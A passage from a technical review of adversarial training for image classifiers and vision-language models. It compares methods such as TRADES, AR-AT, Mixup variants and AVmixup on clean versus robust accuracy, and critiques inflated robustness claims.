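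The largest difference is on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ordinary classifiers get them wrong. *Double Visual Defense* notes that models trained on OpenAI's private data tend to do well on this test. That cannot explain the 36.6-point gap between the adversarially trained model and the standard H/14, because both models were trained on DataComp-1B. Adversarial training appears to reduce accuracy on difficult natural images more than the ordinary ImageNet score suggests.

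Training length accounts for some of the gap. The standard H/14 saw 12.8 billion images in its first stage, 2.5 times as many as ΔCLIP. In *CLIPA-v2*, increasing an H/14's pretraining on another web dataset, LAION-2B, from 2.56 to 12.8 billion images raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.1% to 77.9%. If each doubling adds the same number of points, 2.5 times as many images would add about 2.2 points, leaving a gap of nearly five.

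Whether to subtract those two points depends on the purpose of the comparison. Subtracting them gives a better estimate of the attacks' own effect on clean accuracy. For a developer with a fixed amount of computation, however, the two points are part of the loss, because constructing the attacks leaves less computation for training on more images.

ΔCLIP outperforms OpenAI's model on six of nine further classification datasets, including by 12.3 points on photographs of cars. It is slightly behind on flowers and pets and 23.6 points behind on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. *CLIPA-v2* does not report these tests, so they have no matched reference. ΔCLIP's relative performance varies enough between datasets that a developer would need to test it on the intended task before substituting it for a standard model.

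### Robust vision-language models

CLIP image encoders are also used in larger systems such as LLaVA, which connects one to a language model to describe images and answer questions about them. *Double Visual Defense* built ΔLLaVA with ΔCLIP as the encoder. For Δ²LLaVA, it also attacked the images while training the combined system to follow instructions, with attack budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The table gives scores on clean images. The standard LLaVA in the table uses OpenAI's CLIP-L/14-336.

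| Test | Standard LLaVA | ΔLLaVA | Δ²LLaVA, 4/255 | Δ²LLaVA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 76.6 | 75.9 | 74.1 | 69.4 |
| GQA (questions requiring reasoning) | 62.0 | 61.8 | 59.8 | 57.1 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 54.1 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 53.8 |
| ScienceQA | 69.6 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 46.1 | 45.1 | 44.5 | 38.9 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 85.9 | 84.8 | 84.2 | 83.0 |

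ΔLLaVA scores 1.1 points lower than the standard system on average, and the two versions of Δ²LLaVA score 1.7 and 4.2 points lower. But on VQAv2 under attacks at 8/255, ΔLLaVA reaches 41.1% accuracy and the two Δ²LLaVA versions reach 43.9% and 52.4%, compared with 0% for a standard LLaVA.

*Double Visual Defense* also includes a comparison in which ΔLLaVA scores higher than the standard LLaVA even on clean images, with 74.8% against 71.5% on VQAv2. However, ΔCLIP uses 336-pixel images in that comparison, while the standard LLaVA's OpenAI encoder is listed without the 336-pixel input size. The advantage disappears when both encoders use 336-pixel images, as in the table. Even then, the comparison probably understates the loss of clean accuracy, because OpenAI's encoder is smaller than ΔCLIP's. A LLaVA built on the standard H/14 from *CLIPA-v2* would be a fairer reference, but *Double Visual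 Defense* does not include one.

AdvXL's ViT-g/14 appears to be the largest image classifier trained adversarially from scratch. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) worked with a larger system, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They made only its image encoder robust, using light adversarial fine-tuning. Longer reasoning then made the model much more accurate on attacked images, but helped the unmodified model little. If computation at inference can supply part of the robustness, developers might be able to train with smaller perturbation budgets and lose less clean accuracy. The experiments do not test this, because they compare accuracy under attack and not the clean accuracy lost to achieve it.

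## Does training on clean and adversarial examples together help?

Mixing clean images into adversarial training raises clean accuracy, but in its simplest form it lowers robustness by a similar amount. Methods that keep the two kinds of image partly separate inside the network can improve this trade-off. AR-AT, the best supported of these methods, is about two percentage points more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than a tuned baseline with equal robustness.

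### Weighting the two losses

The simplest way to use both kinds of image is to add their losses:

$$w\,L(\theta,x,y)+(1-w)\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

Setting w = 0 gives the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and w = 1 gives standard training. Because Kurakin and colleagues had recommended batches with both clean and attacked images, Tsipras and colleagues tested whether clean accuracy fell only because training left out clean images. They trained networks on batches that were half clean and half attacked. Each pair in the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack at the training budget, in percent.

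| Dataset and budget | Standard training, clean | Half clean, half attacked | Attacked only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 92.20 | 90.13 / 69.10 | 89.64 / 69.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 92.20 | 88.27 / 55.60 | 86.54 / 57.79 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 92.20 | 84.72 / 37.56 | 79.57 / 41.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 1.25 | 92.20 | 81.74 / 34.45 | 75.75 / 39.76 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 99.31 | 99.17 / 89.51 | 97.37 / 89.92 |

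At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, mixing clean and adversarial examples reduces the clean-accuracy gap from 12.6 to 7.5 points but lowers robust accuracy by 4.4 points. Training with a smaller perturbation budget has a similar effect. In Hou and Liu's series of WRN-28-10 networks, reducing the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by 5.3 points. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it gives little reason to think that mixing improves the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

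MNIST is an exception. Mixing clean and adversarial examples recovers nearly all the lost clean accuracy on MNIST and lowers robustness by 0.4 points. Raghunathan and colleagues attributed the MNIST loss to training that had not converged, so the clean images may simply have helped the network converge.

### TRADES and the weight β

TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, starts from a way of splitting up the robust error:

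$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary. For example, the WRN-94-16 at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a clean error of 6.3% and a boundary error of about 20%.

TRADES has one term for each kind of error. In its usual form for many classes, it minimises the average of

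$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big),$$

where f(x) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another and is zero when they match. Unlike the weighted sum, the second term ignores the true label. A model that wrongly calls a frog a deer pays nothing there as long as it still calls the attacked frog a deer with the same confidence.

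Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two extremes of β with inputs spread evenly along a line and labels that alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so an attack that can move inputs by ε can make it misclassify any of them. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES tends towards the first classifier as β approaches zero and towards the second as β grows without limit.

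Changing this weight moves real networks between less extreme combinations of clean and robust accuracy. When Wu and colleagues, who call the weight λ, raised it from 6 to 18 on WRN-34-10, clean accuracy fell by about 1.2 points for each point gained under PGD.

Small values of β need more careful testing. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100, with ten runs at each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. Such a gap is a sign of gradient masking, in which harmful changes exist but following the gradients doesn't lead the attack to them. With β = 1, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size and learning rate tested, compared with at most one in ten with β = 6.

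Two of their runs with β = 3 differed only in the random seed. The stable run had 53.63% clean accuracy, 24.41% accuracy under PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. The unstable run had 55.93%, 28.72% and 10.42%, respectively. It had higher clean and PGD accuracy than the stable run, but was only about half as robust under AutoAttack. A TRADES curve measured with PGD can therefore greatly overstate robustness where clean accuracy is highest.

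### One normalisation layer for two kinds of image

On ImageNet, training on a simple mix of clean and adversarial examples can remove all robustness, and one suspected cause is batch normalisation. This layer, found in most convolutional networks, subtracts each feature's mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. At test time, it instead uses averages of the means and variances collected during training.

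Suppose that a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on attacked ones. An equal mixture has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.66. After the layer normalises the mixture, the clean images have mean −0.3 and standard deviation 0.6, and the attacked ones have mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1.2, so neither group has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

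Xie and Yuille tested this explanation with a ResNet-152 and targeted attacks at 16/255. They gave some networks two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shared all other layers. The table shows these networks' accuracy when they use the normalisation layers for attacked images on every test image.

| Training images | Normalisation | Steps in training attack | Clean accuracy | 2,000-step PGD accuracy |
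|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked only | one set | 30 | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Equal parts | one set | 30 | 78.0% | 20.9% |
| Equal parts | two sets | 30 | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Attacked only | one set | 5 | 67.0% | 35.9% |
| Equal parts | one set | 5 | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| Equal parts | two sets | 5 | 69.3% | 31.2% |

A network trained on both clean and adversarial examples reached 78.6% clean accuracy, close to the 78.9% of a standard network. Its accuracy was 41.5% under a ten-step attack but fell to 0.2% under a 100-step attack. Normalising the clean and adversarial examples separately restored most of the robustness but lost most of the clean accuracy gained by mixing them.

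Even that small remaining gain disappears when the baseline is tuned. Xie and Yuille found that a network becomes more robust if it uses the collected averages during the last ten epochs of training, as it does at test time. With this change, a network trained only on attacked images with a 20-step attack reached 65.4% clean and 40.0% robust accuracy. The network with two sets of layers, trained on clean images as well and with a 30-step attack, did no better, reaching 64.2% and 39.9%.

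Adversarial training harms the convolutional filters less than these figures suggest. Xie and Yuille took a network trained only on attacked images and retrained just its normalisation layers on clean ones. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, which closed almost two thirds of the gap to standard training. When they instead took a network from standard training and retrained its normalisation layers on attacked images, its robust accuracy was 0%.

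Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, questioned whether mixed batch statistics cause joint training to fail. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with untargeted attacks at 4/255. Robust accuracy fell almost to zero when clean and adversarial images shared one set of normalisation layers, but exceeded 34% when each had its own set. The network was just as robust when the two kinds of image shared means and variances but kept separate scales and offsets. Layers that normalise each image on its own, and so cannot mix statistics, also failed when both kinds of image shared scales and offsets.

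Xie and Yuille had reported a different result with one such layer, group normalisation, which gave 67.5% clean and 39.0% robust accuracy with mixed training. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their own use of a stronger, untargeted attack. Their experiments indicate that the network mainly needs some separate trainable parameters for clean and adversarial images, and doesn't need separate statistics.

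### Adversarial examples that raise clean accuracy

A network with two sets of normalisation layers can also use the set for clean images at test time. AdvProp, introduced by Xie, Tan and colleagues in 2019, does this to improve clean accuracy. The attacked images act as a regulariser, making training harder in a way that discourages overfitting. Normalising them separately keeps them from distorting the features of clean images. In Xie and Yuille's experiment, using the layers for clean images gave about 79.3% clean accuracy, 0.4 points more than standard training.

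PyramidAT, from Herrmann and colleagues (2022), trains vision transformers with the same goal. Its attacks combine changes at several scales, from single pixels to large patches. Both methods are designed to improve accuracy on clean images and on images with natural changes such as blur or an unusual style, not to preserve robustness to strong attacks.

Rebuffi and colleagues wanted to keep both benefits in one network. They used a ViT-B/16, which turns each patch of an image into a vector and adds a learned vector called the classification token. Their network has two such tokens, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shares all other parameters between them. Each token is an adapter, a small set of parameters used for one type of input. The second token adds only 768 parameters to a network of 86 million.

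With the clean token, the network had 83.56% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.92 points higher than with standard training. With the adversarial token, it had 49.87% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack at 4/255, close to the result of ordinary adversarial training. When training used weaker, one-step attacks, clean accuracy was more than a point lower than with standard training, and the network had no robustness even with the adversarial token, probably because of catastrophic overfitting.

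These two accuracies belong to different settings of the network, so they do not show that the clean-accuracy gap has closed. A user rarely knows whether an image has been attacked and must choose a setting in advance. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore blend the tokens:

$$\phi=t\,\phi_{\text{clean}}+(1-t)\,\phi_{\text{adv}}.$$

Moving t from 0 to 1 trades robustness for clean accuracy without retraining or extra computation per image. Blending works here because the two settings share nearly all their weights. Blending failed when Rebuffi and colleagues tried it on the weights of a standard and a robust network that they had trained independently.

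### AR-AT and conflicting gradients

Mixing may also give weak results because the clean and adversarial losses pull the network's weights in conflicting directions. When the angle between their gradients with respect to the weights exceeds 90 degrees, a step that reduces one loss tends to increase the other.

Waseda, Chang and Echizen looked for such conflicts in a network trained with three losses (*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, 2024). Two were classification losses, one for clean images and one for attacked images. The third measured the distance between the network's internal features for an image and for its attacked version. This distance loss conflicted with the classification losses in over 40% of the network's parameters.

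Their method, AR-AT, treats the distance term as two separate pulls. One draws z′ towards z and so removes the effect of the attack. The other draws z towards z′ and so adds the attack's noise to the features of the clean image. AR-AT keeps only the first pull:

$$a\,L(x',y)+b\,L(x,y)+c\,\mathrm{Dist}\big(h(z'),\mathrm{sg}(z)\big).$$

The stop-gradient operation, sg, makes training treat z as a fixed target. The predictor, h, is a small two-layer network that estimates z from z′. It makes training steadier because z′ changes with every new attack. During training, AR-AT also uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images. At test time, every image goes through the layers for attacked images, so the user doesn't have to choose between them.

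After each epoch, the weight a becomes the network's accuracy on clean training images, and b becomes 1 − a. If the network classifies 90% of those images correctly, clean images get a weight of only 0.1.

Waseda and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10, before adding the predictor and the automatic weights. Each pair gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in percent.

| Stop-gradient | Separate normalisation | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
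|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 82.93 / 46.50 | 86.25 / 41.17 |
| yes | no | 82.47 / 45.21 | 86.60 / 42.04 |
| no | yes | 84.35 / 47.96 | 87.13 / 47.31 |
| yes | yes | 85.51 / 49.30 | 88.27 / 47.98 |

Gradient conflict explains only part of these results. In the ResNet-18, the stop-gradient raised the average cosine similarity between the gradients from 0.06 to 0.68, yet both accuracies fell. Separate normalisation helped more, especially with the robustness of the WRN-34-10, even though it left many gradients in conflict. The stop-gradient was clearly useful only when combined with separate normalisation. AR-AT separates the scales and offsets as well as the statistics, so its success is compatible with the finding of Rebuffi and colleagues.

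To compare AR-AT with a strong baseline at equal robustness, Waseda and colleagues varied the training budget of TRADES-AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. They also compared AR-AT with LBGAT, in which a robust network learns to match the outputs of a standard one. The networks in the next table are all WRN-34-10s trained on CIFAR-10 without extra images. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages a network's weights over the later part of training.

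| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES-AWP | 4/255 | 89.36% | 50.67% |
| TRADES-AWP | 5/255 | 87.76% | 52.63% |
| TRADES-AWP | 6/255 | 86.79% | 53.92% |
| TRADES-AWP | 8/255 | 84.88% | 55.35% |
| LBGAT | 8/255 | 88.28% | 52.49% |
| AR-AT | 8/255 | 90.81% | 51.19% |
| AR-AT | 9/255 | 89.83% | 52.60% |
| AR-AT with SWA | 8/255 | 90.06% | 54.03% |

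At about 52.6% robust accuracy, AR-AT has 2.1 points more clean accuracy than TRADES-AWP and 1.6 more than LBGAT. This improvement in the trade-off is too large to be test-set noise. Mądry's wide network with standard training reaches 95.2% clean accuracy, about 5.4 points more than AR-AT and 7.4 more than TRADES-AWP.

With SWA, the advantage over TRADES-AWP grows to 3.3 points at about 54% robust accuracy. But TRADES-AWP did not use SWA, which might have helped it too. Waseda and colleagues list another method, NuAT2, whose clean accuracy rose by 1.6 points and robust accuracy by 3.5 points with weight averaging.

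AR-AT is also not clearly the best method for this architecture. AR-AT with SWA has 1.4 points higher clean accuracy but 3.8 points lower robustness than the WRN-34-10 from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, which was also trained without extra images. Along the TRADES-AWP curve, the same drop in robustness would raise clean accuracy by over three points.

The gains are larger on CIFAR-100. A WRN-34-10 trained with AR-AT reaches 72.51% clean and 24.18% robust accuracy, compared with 59.83% and 23.94% for ordinary adversarial training. However, ARREST, a 2023 method that keeps a robust network's features close to those of a standard network, had already reached 73.05% and 24.32%. AR-AT with SWA is 4.2 points more accurate than LBGAT on clean images and slightly more robust.

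Waseda and colleagues also applied the stop-gradient and separate normalisation to TRADES, together with an extra loss on attacked images. This raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.25% to 85.62%, while its AutoAttack accuracy stayed at 48.5% to 48.6%. Clean accuracy was 80.90% without separate normalisation and 82.13% without the stop-gradient, so the full improvement needed both.

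AR-AT uses separate normalisation layers for clean images during training, then discards them. Using those layers for every image instead raises a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 87.93% to 92.84%, but lowers its accuracy under PGD from 52.13% to 1.98%. A user who also needs robustness therefore can't get most of the extra clean accuracy that separate layers make possible.

### Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training

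Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, act on the gradients directly. At each training step, their method computes the gradient of the clean loss, $g_c$, and that of the adversarial loss, $g_a$, and measures the cosine of the angle between them, φ. The user sets a target cosine γ, such as 0.8. If φ is at or below the target, the method adds just enough of the clean gradient to bring the combined step to the target angle:

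$$g=g_a+\frac{\lVert g_a\rVert\big(\gamma\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}-\varphi\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\big)}{\lVert g_c\rVert\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\;g_c.$$

Suppose the adversarial gradient $g_a$ and the clean gradient $g_c$ both have length 1, and γ = 0.8. If they are perpendicular, the step is $g_a + 1.33\,g_c$. If the cosine between them, φ, is 0.5, the step is $g_a + 0.65\,g_c$. If φ is above 0.8, the method uses only the clean gradient for that step. The method is therefore a weighted sum whose weights depend on how much the gradients conflict, and it is designed to favour clean accuracy.

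Xue and colleagues also proved that their measure of conflict, which combines the angle between the two gradients with their lengths, is at most proportional to the square of the perturbation budget. With a budget of zero, the gradients are identical. The bound is consistent with the observation that larger budgets reduce clean accuracy more, but it does not prove that conflict causes the drop in accuracy.

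In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with γ = 0.8 had 86.59% clean accuracy and 74.42% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 82.39% and 47.03% for an equally weighted sum of losses. The AutoAttack results in the paper's 2024 version are far lower than the PGD results. The table compares them with results for the ResNet-18s of Waseda and colleagues.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
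|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-aware, γ = 0.8 | 86.59% | 74.42% | 35.17% |
| Conflict-aware, γ = 0.9 | 90.09% | 70.21% | 24.72% |
| Adversarial training (Waseda and colleagues) | 83.77% | – | 42.42% |
| AR-AT | 87.82% | – | 49.02% |

The 39-point drop in accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack is strong evidence of gradient masking. Another sign is that PGD accuracy fell only to 70.33% when the attack was allowed to make changes four times as large, up to 32 brightness levels per pixel value. Changes that large should lower accuracy much further.

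To argue that gradient masking did not explain their method's robustness, Xue and colleagues ran Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Their method again scored higher than the weighted sum. But in the same test, a ResNet-18 with standard training kept 70.30% accuracy, more than the 68.08% of the network trained on the weighted sum, so the attack in this test was too weak to tell robust networks from fragile ones.

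AR-AT is 1.2 points more accurate than the γ = 0.8 network on clean images and 13.9 points more robust under AutoAttack. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the conflict-aware network gains 2.8 points of clean accuracy but loses 7.3 points of robustness. This is a worse trade-off than TRADES-AWP achieves with a smaller training budget. On CIFAR-100, Xue and colleagues did include AutoAttack when comparing their method with the weighted sum, and reported a smaller advantage there. The CIFAR-10 results give no good evidence that gradient projection reduces the clean-accuracy cost.

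## Does interpolating between training inputs help?

Blending training images raises the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks but usually makes them less robust. Two of the original methods appeared to raise clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six percentage points without reducing robustness. However, researchers had tested them mainly with PGD, and methods of this kind have since proved much less robust against AutoAttack. The evidence is better for CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, when training also averages the network's weights. RAAT, a 2026 method that blends two versions of the same image, has produced small gains.

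### Mixup

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

The training algorithm draws the weight λ at random between 0 and 1. Suppose it blends a frog image with a truck image and draws λ = 0.7. If a pixel has the value 120 in the frog image and 200 in the truck image, its blended value is 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 200 = 144. The target becomes 70% frog and 30% truck.

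A network trained only on unblended images can switch abruptly from "frog" to "truck" at any point between a frog image and a truck image. Mixup trains on blended images, which makes the switch gradual and discourages boundaries that bend around individual training images. The blends also act as extra training examples. Both effects could recover clean accuracy if adversarial training loses it because there is too little data or the boundary is too complex.

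Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, examined another possible cause of lower clean accuracy, that adversarially trained networks keep too much irrelevant detail about each image. They froze each network's internal features and trained a small second network to predict random labels from them, a task that gets easier the more detail the features contain. The second network fitted 92% of the random labels after standard training and 97% after adversarial training. The figure fell to 71% when adversarial training included Manifold Mixup, which can blend internal features as well as pixels. Interpolation therefore removes detail, but the experiment does not show that removing it improves clean accuracy.

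Mixup cannot replace adversarial training. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020) proved that Mixup gives some protection against one-step attacks, and Lamb and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Without adversarial training, their wide CIFAR-10 network had 67% accuracy under a one-step attack at 8/255 when trained with Mixup and 43% when trained without it. But the Mixup network had only 0.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD.

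*Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that the gradual change Mixup encourages helps clean accuracy but not robustness. A robust network should keep the same answer throughout the region an attacker can reach and change it only beyond that region.

### Interpolated Adversarial Training

Lamb and colleagues' method uses Mixup on both clean and attacked images. At each training step, it blends pairs of clean images and computes the loss. It then attacks the unblended images with seven-step PGD, blends the attacked images in pairs, and computes a second loss using the blended labels. The network learns from the average of the two losses.

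The table gives results for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained baseline also used equal parts clean and attacked images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.57% | 0.0% |
| Standard with Mixup | 96.75% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.68% | 45.13% |
| Interpolated adversarial | 93.55% | 45.11% |

Mixup also improves the standard network's clean accuracy. When both networks use Mixup, the clean-accuracy gap is 3.2 points, compared with 7.9 when neither does. Comparing the adversarially trained network with a standard one trained without Mixup would understate the gap at 2.0 points. On the smaller PreActResNet-18, Mixup raised clean accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered PGD accuracy by 0.6.

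Tests at other attack sizes suggest that the PreActResNet-18 had effectively trained against weaker attacks. At 2/255, its accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 71.5% for the ordinary adversarially trained network. At 10/255, its accuracy was lower, at 21.5% compared with 25.3%. Training with smaller perturbations would produce the same pattern.

Blending after the attack weakens the perturbation. If the attack raises a pixel value by 8 levels in the frog image and lowers the same value by 8 in the truck image, the blended value changes by only 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.2 levels when λ = 0.7. If the signs are unrelated, every value moves by the full 8 levels, and λ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average size of the change is 6 levels. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) points out that the blended perturbation is also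 no longer the most damaging one for the blended image.

That paper also tested Lamb and colleagues' method with AutoAttack, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The method reached 86.45% clean and 41.27% robust accuracy, compared with 84.15% and 44.71% for ordinary adversarial training, so it gained 2.3 points of clean accuracy and lost 3.4 points of robust accuracy. Waseda and colleagues gained 2.9 points of clean accuracy and lost only 2.7 points of robust accuracy by reducing the training budget of TRADES-AWP from 8/255 to 5/255. The networks differ, but the comparison provides no evidence that interpolation improves the trade-off. Part of the method's gain in clean accuracy may not come from interpolation, since the ordinary adversarial training baseline, unlike the baseline Lamb and colleagues used, was trained only on attacked images.

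Results were more favourable to Lamb and colleagues' method on ImageNet photographs that a generative model had re-created. Its clean accuracy was 76.75%, compared with 73.31% for ordinary adversarial training and 74.72% for standard training. Under 50-step PGD, it was only 1.3 points less accurate than ordinary adversarial training. The paper reports no AutoAttack results for these networks.

An obvious fix is to blend the images first and then attack the result. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training* tried this with its own attack, which also alters images through a generative model, and found that the order made almost no difference. Blending first gave 83.16% clean and 47.58% robust accuracy, and attacking first gave 83.08% and 47.59%. But the blending weight λ came from a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1, so about four in five blends were more than 90% one image, and the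 order of the steps could hardly matter.

### Adversarial Vertex Mixup

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, blended each image with a heavily attacked copy of itself. Their method, AVmixup, first runs PGD to find a perturbation δ within the budget. It then multiplies δ by a factor γ, usually 2, to reach a point outside the budget called the adversarial vertex. The training image lies at a random position between the original and the vertex:

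$$\hat x=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)(x+\gamma\delta),\qquad \hat y=\alpha\,\phi(y,\lambda_1)+(1-\alpha)\,\phi(y,\lambda_2).$$

Here φ(y, λ) is a softened label that gives probability λ to the correct class and divides the rest equally among the others. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues set λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1. The target for an unaltered image of a frog is therefore 100% frog, and the target at the vertex is 10% for each of the ten classes. The ordinary attacked image is halfway between them, with a target of 55% frog and 5% for each other class.

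With a WRN-34-10, AVmixup had 93.24% clean accuracy, compared with 86.88% for PGD training and 95.48% for standard training. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 58.23%, almost 12 points higher than with PGD training. On CIFAR-100, AVmixup appeared to gain more than 13 points on both measures.

Two of the CIFAR-10 results suggest that PGD overstated this robustness. When the attack went from 10 steps to 20, AVmixup's accuracy fell by 4.4 points, while the PGD-trained network's fell by 1.4. When Lee and colleagues replaced the attack's cross-entropy loss with one based on differences between logits, AVmixup's advantage shrank from 11.9 points to 6.3. They warned that AVmixup might not withstand attacks unlike those used in training.

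They then combined AVmixup with Feature Scatter, which accounts for the relations between images in a batch when perturbing them. The combination reached 92.37% clean accuracy and 82.31% under 20-step PGD. That would make it far more robust than the WRN-94-16 that now leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, but the result is hard to believe. The target probability of the correct class was 0.5 for the clean image and 0.7 at the vertex, so the network learned to become more confident as an image moved in the attack's direction. With 0.3 at the vertex instead, clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 92.82%, but PGD accuracy fell to 57.67%.

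A 25-point change from the labels alone suggests that the labels had distorted the gradients PGD follows. On CIFAR-100, the combined network was even slightly more accurate under a one-step attack (78.92%) than on clean images (78.62%). RobustBench lists no AVmixup model for CIFAR-10, so these claims can't be compared with a leaderboard figure.

### Adversarial Interpolation Training and weak attacks

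Zhang and Xu's *Adversarial Interpolation Training* (2019) interpolates in a looser sense. It pairs each training image with a second one, then changes the first within the perturbation budget to move the network's internal features towards those of the second. This change is both the attack and the interpolation. The network trains on the altered image with a softened label.

The paper reported 68.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Croce and Hein measured 36.45%. RobustBench lists the model with that figure and 90.25% clean accuracy. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for individual attacks, in percent, to show which attacks account for the 32-point difference. It also includes Feature Scatter and the model from Mądry's group. The logit-ratio attacks use the loss that Croce and Hein designed for AutoAttack.

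| Attack at 8/255 | Adversarial Interpolation Training | Feature Scatter | Mądry's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.40 | 64.42 | 44.75 |
| Square Attack | 66.88 | 59.12 | 53.10 |
| Logit ratio, any wrong class | 49.40 | 48.96 | 46.03 |
| Logit ratio, nine wrong classes in turn | 37.54 | 37.29 | 44.28 |
| AutoAttack | 36.45 | 36.64 | 44.04 |

Adversarial Interpolation Training looks 27 points more robust than the model from Mądry's group under the cross-entropy attack, but it is almost eight points less robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also lowered the interpolation-trained model's accuracy more than the cross-entropy attack did, a sign that the model's gradients were misleading.

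An attack can raise the loss without changing the network's prediction. Suppose that a network gives the correct class a probability of 40% and three others 20% each. An attack could change these to 28% for the correct class and 24% for each of the others, or to 35% for the correct class and 38%, 14% and 13% for the others. The first change gives a higher cross-entropy loss, because the correct class has a lower probability, but only the second makes the network misclassify the input. An attack that only maximises cross-entropy would produce the first.

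Soft labels make this more likely, because they train the network to spread the remaining probability over many classes. An attack that tries each wrong class in turn concentrates that probability on one class at a time, which is probably why it worked much better here. It made little difference to the model from Mądry's group, which was trained on ordinary labels.

The corrected figures give no reason to prefer Adversarial Interpolation Training. TRADES-AWP with a training budget of 4/255 has 0.9 points lower clean accuracy but 14 points higher robust accuracy, and AR-AT is better on both measures, though both of these methods used a somewhat larger network.

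### CutMix, weight averaging and transformers

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. If a rectangle from a truck image covers 30% of a frog image, the label is 70% frog and 30% truck. Unlike in Mixup, each pixel comes from a single image.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* found that CutMix helps adversarial training when combined with averaging the network's weights over training. Averaging works best if the network stays robust throughout, but adversarially trained networks tend to overfit in later epochs. CutMix delays that overfitting, so there are more good weights to average.

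This may account for the 1.1-point rise in clean accuracy between the 2020 and 2021 WRN-70-16 models trained with extra real images. Robust accuracy also rose, so the gain did not come simply from giving up robustness.

Findings on vision transformers conflict. Standard recipes for these networks rely on heavy augmentation, including Mixup and CutMix. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* reported that adversarial training worked better without it. Singh and colleagues, however, used heavy augmentation successfully for both ConvNeXts and transformers. They started from networks that already had standard training, which may explain the difference. A network that already recognises objects can probably learn from blended and attacked images together, but this may be too hard for one that starts from random weights.

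### RAAT and examples near the decision boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, began with an experiment on images that a network barely classifies correctly. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, and called a correctly classified image a boundary example if an attack of 0.8/255 could change the network's prediction. They then reduced the training perturbation to 0.8/255 or to zero, either for the boundary examples or for the other correctly classified images.

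Weakening the attack on boundary examples hardly affected robustness, and clean accuracy improved when the perturbation was small but not zero. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust. Wang and colleagues concluded that full-strength attacks on boundary examples complicate the decision boundary without making the network more robust.

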